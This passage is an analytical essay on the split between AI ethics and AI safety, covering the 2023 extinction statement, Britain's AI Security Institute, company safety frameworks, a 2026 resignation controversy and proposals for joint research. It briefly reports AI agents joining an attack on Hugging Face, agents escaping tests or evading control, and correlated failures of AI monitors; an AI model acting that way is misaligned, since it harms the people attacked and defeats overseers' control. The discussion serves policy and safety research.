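The second public statement of 2023, released on 30 May, was only one sentence long. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe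 risks.

The statement compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war but not with discrimination. The organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but not in the statement itself, that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt.

The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who had signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger was further off, the harms AI was already causing were more urgent and should come first. They also expected people misusing AI to cause any harm a rogue system could, and to do so much sooner.

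The second half of the dilemma is weak, because a distant danger may need early work. If dangerous systems are ten years away and researchers need ten years to learn how to control them, the research is urgent now. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, made a similar point about pandemics, which he said the public wasn't thinking about before COVID-19. An executive who thinks the danger is close has a harder time answering the first half, and in 2026 people inside the companies made much the same complaint.

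Each side's unflattering view of the other had some basis. Safety researchers often thought their critics denied that advanced AI was possible. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues called powerful digital minds "imaginary", but Lazar and his co-authors accepted that recent progress might have made a rogue system more likely. The critics thought safety researchers were saying that present harms hardly mattered. The organisers of both statements denied this, but some prominent signatories came close to saying it. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, as saying that once humans are extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". When a CNN interviewer asked Hinton why he had not spoken up after Google fired Gebru, he replied that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini,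 then fellows at the Center for AI Safety, wrote in The Boston Globe that people should avoid such rhetoric.

### Britain's institute drops bias

Governments also had to decide which harms their new AI institutions would study. When Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in October 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

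On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

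Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, defended the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, writing that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI (Kyle, 2025). In a written statement to Parliament, he added that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This does not accurately describe the remit that Sunak announced, but it may describe the institute's daily work, since its chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that it had focused on security from the start.

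The change is weaker evidence for the distraction argument than it first appears. Kyle's stated reasons were national security, crime and economic growth, and he did not say that extinction mattered more than bias. He also didn't separate present harms from future ones. Fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms, stayed in the remit, and so did loss of control, since Kyle warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He removed bias along with freedom of speech and wrote that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias", which suggests he saw bias as a political question rather than a technical one.

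Critics had different objections. Experts told LBC that the government was turning from safety to national security (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, 2025). In its *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute pointed to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses that could make them a threat in defence work.

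In July 2026 the government announced a plan to abolish Kyle's former department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). This makes his assurance about bias less secure, because the programmes meant to address discrimination now depend on whoever inherits them.

### Thresholds for weapons but not discrimination

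Companies that build frontier models publish safety frameworks, in which they promise certain precautions once a model becomes capable of something dangerous. A company might promise, for example, to add strong safeguards before releasing a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. According to *Whose Safety?*, which relies partly on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold at which discrimination would trigger precautions.

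It reports two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

The omission has a technical reason. A capability threshold suits a danger that appears when a model learns to do something new, but a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, and the harm depends on how people use it. A company could still set a threshold for a model's results. Suppose it gave a model 10,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicants' names, and the model recommended 50% of applicants with typically white names and 47% of those with typically Black names. With that many applications, chance could not plausibly explain a gap of three percentage points. The company could promise not to sell the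 model for hiring until the gap fell below one point. It would have to choose a measure of fairness and defend the one-point limit, but it already makes a similar judgment when it decides how much help with a weapon is too much.

A company that leaves discrimination out of its framework may still test for it under another policy, but a framework is supposed to commit the company to act on a bad result. California's 2025 law on frontier models also concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control, which means that much the same list of risks now has legal force there.

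*Whose Safety?* also claims that the frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and therefore which research people can fund and publish. This is plausible, but the paper's publication data cannot establish it. Researchers may study jailbreaks because companies' frameworks require safeguards against misuse, or companies may have written their frameworks around dangers researchers already knew how to test.

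### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. His colleagues had heard this accusation before, and one wrote that he "took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed many of his colleagues.

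Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind worried that AI would kill everyone "either via near-term risks or long-term risks or both". His use of "near-term" for a risk of human extinction would have been unusual in 2023.

Coxon was in effect pressing the first half of the dilemma that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had posed to the executives three years earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 12 September with an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him. A joint slowdown is less than the dilemma requires, but the companies had reasons not to act alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Chinese competitors might catch up. The American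 companies also feared that an agreement among themselves would break competition law.

President Trump rejected the executives' calls two days later, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed the fear that AI would wipe out humanity, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". But the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both called for strong restrictions on AI at a conference in Washington that month.

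| | Main concerns | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Catastrophe, including biological weapons | Regulation and a coordinated slowdown |
| Sanders | Corporate power, threats to working people | An immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence, a treaty with China |
| Bannon | Jobs, the power of technology companies, child safety, traditional values | Slower development, a national regulator, no American AI technology for China |
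| Trump | Losing the race with China | Rapid expansion without a slowdown |
| AI ethics researchers | Bias, surveillance, exploited workers, concentrated power | Transparency and accountable companies |

Most of the disagreements among these people do not follow the division between AI ethics and AI safety. Sanders wants the pause that many safety campaigners want, but much of his case is about "oligarchs" and workers. He and Bannon agree that AI companies have too much power, but Sanders would negotiate with China and Bannon would cut it off. David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, dismisses warnings as fearmongering, as the DAIR reply did in 2023. But Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted regulation to force companies to be open, while Sacks wants as little regulation as possible.

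Some remedies appeal to people from several groups. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed a law that would treat AI systems as products and allow claims when they cause harm. Depending on how courts read it, such a law could help both a person rejected by a biased system and a company attacked by a rogue agent. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, has also broadened its aims. Its *Our Position on AI* calls for a pause but also opposes mass surveillance and near-monopolies by AI companies. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had accused the institute of ignoring this concentration of power.

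### Where AI ethics researchers stand

AI ethics researchers still think society should focus on the harms AI already causes, and some still call extinction a distraction. Texas Public Radio lists their concerns as biased systems, exploited workers, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, the environmental cost of data centres and the power of technology companies. Prominent figures now share several of these concerns. Sanders has proposed a moratorium on new data centres and a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, with the money going into a public wealth fund. Concern about discrimination has gained less support, and neither Texas Public Radio nor The New York Times reports any demand about it from Sanders or Bannon.

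Many researchers and campaigners on this side also object to the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises leading proponents of AI for presenting it as inevitable, and cites Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build a machine with general intelligence. The DAIR reply had already described the race to build larger models as a series of profit-driven decisions that companies could make differently. Safety campaigners who want to ban superintelligence must also believe it can be prevented, since a ban would otherwise be pointless. The two groups may still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible.

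In November 2026, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro tried to claim the word "safety" for AI ethics. They argue in *Whose Safety?* that the effects of anti-Black racism are catastrophic, and that nobody can achieve safety without addressing it. They blame money and political influence for the rise of AI safety at the expense of AI ethics. The British remit and the companies' frameworks support their complaint that the institutions that define safety now give less weight to discrimination. The causes are less clear, since Kyle appealed to national security and the frameworks omit discrimination partly for technical reasons.

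### Sincere but mistaken

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of the 2023 extinction statement, observe that most people discussing the Coxon affair believed either that extinction was a real and imminent danger or that the warnings were a trick to create hype or win favourable rules. They think such warnings can be sincere but wrong, and can make AI less safe.

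Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the case for preparing better. A 2019 report warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Governments did not prepare, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, and that Amodei's claim that swarms of agents might take over the internet deserves study. But they see AI as amplifying existing weaknesses, and they object to treating biological attacks, for instance, as a problem to solve by aligning models.

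More broadly, they expect AI to be about as important as the Industrial Revolution and no more. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Most tools for predicting crime or child abuse still use decades-old statistical methods, largely because people find it hard to anticipate how more complex models will fail.

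Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that fear of extinction crowds out better-supported concerns in the news. They say the agents' attacks over the summer received a tiny fraction of the attention that Coxon's resignation did. Only about half a percent of Americans tell Gallup that AI or computer technology is the country's most important problem, so a story about AI needs to be dramatic to reach most people. However, the experiments on extinction headlines did not test effects on news coverage, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer no count of articles. The resignation may also have alerted people who had missed the attacks, because Coxon gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his reasons for leaving.

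People who issue these warnings dispute that the warnings do harm. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said researchers had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, and that "a bit of a dam break" had followed Coxon's resignation. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted a new regulatory agency. But the warnings also made it easy for the administration to attack effective altruism. It is too early to know whether the warnings will lead to better laws or only to stronger opposition.

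Other replies concern how dangerous AI is. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that includes human extinction. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but denies that this is the question that matters. It treats biological attacks as the most concrete route to catastrophe. If that is right, the slow adoption of AI by courts and hospitals offers little protection, because a few attackers could use AI before those institutions do. The post also claims that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Such failures would be a good reason to doubt their other predictions about what AI cannot do,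 though people might still be able to control an AI that is more persuasive than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

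## Proposals for reconciling the framings

Some researchers want a concept that covers both discrimination and extinction, so that people can treat them as parts of one problem. Others think that AI ethics and AI safety can cooperate without a shared concept. Either kind of proposal might help people translate each other's claims, accept the same evidence or rank harms on a shared scale. Most proposals help with translation, but none provides a shared scale for ranking harms.

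### How present harms could add up to a collapse

Most writers on existential risk have imagined a sudden disaster. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible kills the people who might switch it off and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he understood a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

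The accumulative hypothesis has five steps:

1. Various AI systems cause local problems, such as fake recordings before an election or a wave of job losses in one industry.
2. The problems spread, because economic, political and military systems depend on one another.
3. They amplify each other. A government might increase surveillance, for example, which makes citizens resist, which leads the government to watch them more closely.
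4. Institutions become slower to repair the damage.
5. A shock that society would once have survived pushes it past a threshold.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and people cannot tell real recordings from fakes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

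Supporting the hypothesis requires evidence both that AI does damage and that institutions repair it too slowly. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 100 units. AI reduces this capacity by 5 units a year, and courts, journalists and engineers restore 4, so it falls to 70 after 30 years. If the damage also slows repairs, so that society restores only 4% of its remaining capacity each year, capacity falls to 70 after about 20 years and to zero after about 41. But if society can restore 5 units every year, the damage doesn't accumulate, however many harms occur.

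Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, whereas an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Her scenario also includes a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents. A shock that large could overwhelm a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion contributed.

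### What would count as evidence

Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations and for monitoring that could warn when disruptions are approaching a dangerous level. She leaves open how to set that level. A simulation can show that the steps toward it are possible under certain assumptions, but data are needed to show that they are happening.

One way to test the hypothesis is to compare how long places take to recover from similar blackouts or floods. If it is right, recovery should slow where AI-made disinformation and dependence on automated services have spread the most, even among equally rich places. Ecologists already treat slower recovery from small disturbances as a sign that a lake may be close to a sudden change. Recovery times that stayed the same for decades while AI spread would count against the hypothesis. Researchers would also need to show that harms amplify each other. Suppose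 disinformation alone delays an evacuation by two hours, and a faulty automated warning alone delays it by three. A five-hour delay from both together would mean the harms merely add up, but a ten-hour delay would be evidence of amplification.

The idea translates well between the two framings. An ethics researcher can describe the loss of privacy and trust in her own terms, while a safety researcher can see the same losses as steps towards a catastrophe. It also gives both researchers something to measure.

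The accumulative hypothesis works less well for ranking harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. If harms matter because they could lead to collapse, disinformation that damages an election deserves far more attention than a hiring model that wrongly rejects 400 women without disrupting courts or employers. A relational theorist would reply that those women are wronged whether or not civilisation survives. Using the hypothesis to set priorities would therefore mean accepting much of the longtermist's view of what matters.

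### Calling all of it safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the broad definition of AI safety, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They use conceptual engineering, a method for working out which concept would serve people best, whatever they currently mean by the word. They want a concept that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps reduce harm.

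One proposal compares its definition of AI safety with two narrower ones. If AI safety covered only catastrophes from future systems, it would leave out much of the field's ordinary work, because most experiments use existing models and have no deep connection to extinction. A language model can give bomb-making instructions and produce hate speech because its training text contained both. If AI safety were a branch of safety engineering, it would leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

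Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think a focus on catastrophe turns people away for bad reasons. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, but only the team claiming that its result applies to dangerous future systems would count as doing AI safety. Researchers who already accept the field's assumptions are the most likely to make that claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want conferences to publish both kinds of work, companies to stop separating their ethics and safety teams, and funders to support projects that don't mention catastrophe.

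Their definition of AI safety is broad, but it leaves out part of AI ethics. They exclude many questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people already harmed, because these are not mainly about reducing harm. For example, an applicant may deserve an explanation of why software rejected her even if the explanation prevents no future mistake. The relational theorist's main complaint would therefore still fall outside the shared field.

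Critics often object that broad definitions hide priorities. An organisation that calls everything safety can spend nearly all its money on weapons risks, or on offensive language, and still claim to cover the rest. The remit of Britain's AI Safety Institute originally included bias, but the government dropped it in February 2025. Harding and Kirk-Giannini address a related worry, that catastrophic risks would get less attention under a broad definition. They say that work on these risks would no longer take priority automatically, but would still take priority if it reduced harm more than other work, which they suspect it would not.

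This reply assumes that people can agree on which work reduces harm more, but longtermists and people who count only the living often cannot. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that choosing projects on any basis other than merit would probably reduce harm less, but they assume a community that judges each project's merit correctly. Real committees make mistakes, and specialists can get more done when they do not have to justify their subject every year. Cancer researchers, for example, would probably achieve less if they had to keep proving that cancer mattered more than malaria.

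### A shared list without shared weights

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists into a public database. It sorts them into 24 types, including unfair discrimination, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. It also records whether a person or an AI system causes each risk, whether the harm is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. This last category has little to do with the distinction between near-term and long-term risk, because a biased hiring tool and a rogue superintelligence could both cause harm after deployment.

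The database helps with translation. "Privacy", for example, can mean either that a model should not leak personal details from its training data or that people should be free from government surveillance. A company that promises to protect privacy can use the database to say which it means. It can also use the database to check for omissions, since the average list covered only 8 of the 24 types.

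The number of lists that mention a risk is a poor measure of how serious it is. Only 7% of the lists mention risks from several AI systems interacting, yet about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Slattery and colleagues say they could not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how the risks interact. Without data on those interactions, researchers cannot use the database to test the accumulative hypothesis.

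Several of the same researchers then tried to supply the weights. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate how much harm each of the 24 types would do by late 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds.

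If organisations added no further safeguards, the experts expected AI with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers to be equally severe on average, at 3.49. But they put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. That gap may be due to chance, but it shows why average severity alone cannot settle priorities, since someone who mainly fears the worst outcomes would start with dangerous capabilities.

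The scale also contains value judgements. A harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to 100 times the financial threshold. Extinction falls into the same category as a loss of just over $100 billion. This may help explain why the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years.

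Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and say that a lasting authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Changing a threshold could change which risks pass the 10% mark. The survey is useful evidence of what a large group of experts believes, but its designers had to choose a common scale before it could begin.

### Reasons to cooperate

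Researchers can help each other without agreeing on a timescale. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that people who worry about the distant future should care about present policy, because research directions, rules and collaborations that begin now could affect what happens later. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect credit-scoring software could later use the same staff and legal powers to inspect more dangerous systems. People who work on present harms can in turn use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

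These links give each side a reason to read the other's work, but they do not show that whatever helps now will also help later. An early law might give regulators useful practice, or it might establish a weak form of inspection that companies then defend for decades.

Baum proposed an alliance of people concerned with AI's effects on society, whichever period they worried about. He wanted them to win over colleagues who built AI mainly for its scientific interest. He suggested promoting social benefit as a professional norm, researching ways to make any AI system more beneficial, and supporting policies that would improve all AI. He thought it would often be best to emphasise near-term AI, because more researchers and policymakers were interested in it.

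This proposal made sense in 2018, when many AI researchers paid little attention to social effects. It is less useful now that almost every AI company claims to benefit society. Two people can want social benefit and still disagree about whether a company should spend its last $10 million on audits of hiring algorithms or on experiments with deceptive models.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher try to make the debate over the two framings more productive. They recommend separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. For example, how likely people are to lose control of an AI system should be assessed apart from who benefits when executives talk about it. Extinction could be a real danger even if Ryan Calo is right that companies prefer vague talk of it to expensive rules against bias.

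The separation helps people agree on evidence by stopping them from treating a speaker's motives as proof that a claim is false. But it is hard to maintain completely. Much of the data comes from companies with a financial interest in the result, so motives affect how much we should trust the data. Politics also affects what researchers measure. When California defined catastrophic risk as harm from a single incident, it excluded slow harms before anyone had estimated their probability.

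### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in the 1990s that people often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Three people might vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because humans have duties to other creatures, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it could yield a medicine. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, and thought judges who disagree about deep principles often decide cases this way.

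In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argue that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns can cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own perspectives. For example, both groups might support a law that protects employees who report dangerous or unlawful uses of AI. Those with near-term concerns may be thinking of a worker who discovers that her company's lending model discriminates, and those with long-term concerns of an engineer who sees AI agents escaping from a test.

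The proposal requires less agreement than the three tests do. Its supporters have to understand the law in roughly the same way, but they need not accept the same evidence for it or rank the harms it would reveal. This makes the proposal practical, because legislatures nearly always have to act before philosophers agree.

The disagreement can return when someone has to apply the law. Suppose the law creates an office with 100 investigators, but investigating every complaint would take 80 people for discrimination and another 60 for dangerous models. The law's supporters did not agree on which complaints the office should leave uninvestigated. They could divide the staff equally or have a minister decide, but that would settle the question by compromise or authority rather than by a common measure of the two kinds of harm.

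### Forms that different groups can use

Some agreements last because people share an object rather than a policy. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer published a study of an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley. The museum's director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve Californian nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. They worked together using specimens, maps and standard forms for recording where an animal had been caught. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, meaning objects flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

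Engineers, lawyers and sociologists could use the same reports on AI incidents without accepting one another's definitions of harm. Each report might record which system was involved, what it did, who was affected, what safeguards were in place and what warnings the company had received. An engineer could search thousands of reports for a common fault, and a lawyer could look for companies that had ignored warnings. A sociologist might notice that the people affected were mostly poor.

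The design of the form still favours some users. If it has no field for who was affected, nobody can use the reports to find discrimination. A field for the date and time of an incident would suit the Hugging Face break-in but not the software that overlooked sick Black patients, because that harm consisted of thousands of ordinary decisions, none of which looked like an incident on its own.

Finding such patterns takes an audit, in which outsiders test a system or examine its records. With access to one model, auditors could compare its treatment of men and women, and then try to get dangerous instructions out of it. A report on both tests would give researchers of near-term and long-term risks evidence they accept, but the auditors would still have to decide how to divide their time between the tests.

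### Five shared research problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and research problems, and argue only for bridging research problems. They doubt that merging the communities' worldviews would be desirable, and the communities may also have incompatible priorities and funding. But when both fields study a problem separately, they miss each other's insights and sometimes reinvent each other's methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify five opportunities for joint work from the small group of papers that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own.

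| Problem | Concern from AI ethics | Concern from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluations prove | Tests may miss a model's effects on people | Tests may measure the wrong property of a model |
| How safeguards conflict | Protective measures can hurt marginalised groups | Technical protection works only under some conditions |
| Open models | Who controls AI and who can afford it | Criminals may misuse a released model |
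| Many AI systems together | Shared components can cause shared failures | Agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together |
| Oversight of the race to build AI | Accountability for harm | Competition discourages precautions |

Conflicts between safeguards are a good subject for joint research, because each field tends to notice only some of the effects. For example, a filter might block 90% of abusive messages, but also 2% of harmless messages in standard American English and 6% of those in African American English. A stricter setting might block 97% of abusive messages, but raise those error rates to 4% and 15%.

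A safety team that measured only abuse would call the stricter filter setting an improvement, while an ethics team that measured only wrongful blocking would call it a step backwards. A joint study would report all the figures, and could also ask speakers of African American English which setting they prefer, because they may be both targeted by the abuse and wrongly blocked by the filter. This doesn't require translating "safety" into "fairness", although someone would still have to choose a setting.

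Other conflicts are mathematical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that training a model to be both private and robust against attack is harder than training it to be either one alone. A law that required both would therefore be harder to comply with than separate estimates for each requirement would suggest.

The fields' interests match more closely on failures shared by many systems. Suppose ten employers use hiring models that each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If the models make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. If all ten employers use the same underlying model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. An auditor who tests each employer's system separately will find a 20% error rate in both cases and miss that the shared model can exclude the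 same people from a whole industry.

Safety researchers face the same calculation when they use AI systems to supervise agents. Ten monitors that each miss 20% of attacks would almost never all miss the same one if their errors were independent, but ten copies of one monitor might. Researchers in both settings need to measure how often systems fail together, and could share methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this subject among those that engage with or integrate the other field, so a modest research programme could add a lot.

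### The costs of bridging

Bridging can produce a false consensus, in which people endorse the same words and postpone their disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify the positions on various risks and remedies in papers that engage with or integrate the other field. It classified 71% of the positions as endorsement, 26% as conditional acceptance and only 1.4% as rejection. These figures could reflect broad agreement between the fields, but some of the themes are very general. For example, a campaigner for open models and an opponent could both endorse the need for "negotiated boundaries" between openness and security while wanting opposite laws.

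Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers develop a vocabulary that distinguishes factual disputes from conflicts of values. A joint paper could follow this advice by stating what its authors still disagree about and what evidence, if any, would change their minds, so that readers know the limits of the agreement.

Co-optation is a danger when one partner has more money or power. A company could invite two fairness researchers to join a safety team of 40, mention discrimination in its next report, and keep the same priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may use the other field's concerns as this kind of rhetorical cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a narrow definition of safety lets companies talk about it while resisting effective regulation, but a broad one gives them more cheap projects to advertise. The weaker partner can protect itself better if it has its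 own budget, a vote on priorities and the right to publish criticism.

Which partner is weaker depends on the setting. Safety researchers usually have better access to AI companies, where much of their work takes place, but a civil rights foundation could invite them just for the sake of appearances.

Separate research also has advantages. Suppose two groups each have a 40% chance of overlooking a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that both overlook it is 16%. If they merge and come to share the same assumptions, it could rise to 40%. Separate groups can also pursue ideas that a joint committee would reject, and critics whose jobs don't depend on a project can criticize it more freely. But groups that never read each other's work may spend years duplicating it. Researchers can avoid much of this duplication by sharing data and criticism while keeping separate budgets and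 research plans.

### A law to share and a choice to make

People in AI ethics and AI safety could both support a law that required companies to report serious AI incidents to a public body and allow independent audits. The law could cover patterns of discrimination, sudden failures and near misses. It would give people in AI ethics evidence about those AI already harms, and people in AI safety early warnings about agents that evade control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields discuss public oversight, including the need for auditing standards that companies do not set themselves. Only 1 of the 21 bridging papers from AI ethics discusses public oversight, although accountability is one of that field's main concerns.

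Under the law, small companies would struggle with the paperwork, and criminals could learn from a published report how to repeat an attack. The public body could exempt minor incidents and keep some technical details secret for a time. Supporters would disagree about these limits, but neither side would have to give up its main aim.

Proposals for reconciling the framings still leave a choice about whether a company may release a very capable model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Once the weights are released, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Outside researchers can examine it, and its users no longer depend on a few companies that might raise prices or withdraw it. But users can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

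A government can delay the release of a model's weights while it tests the model, or give the weights only to approved researchers. These measures reduce the disagreement, but at some point the government must either allow general release or forbid it. Even if everyone accepted that release would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000, or ten expected deaths a year, they would still have to decide how much independence from a handful of companies is worth that risk.

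Both communities would be split over whether to release the model's weights. Some ethics researchers would oppose release because people could use the model to make intimate images of others without their consent, while some safety researchers would want the weights to study how the model works.
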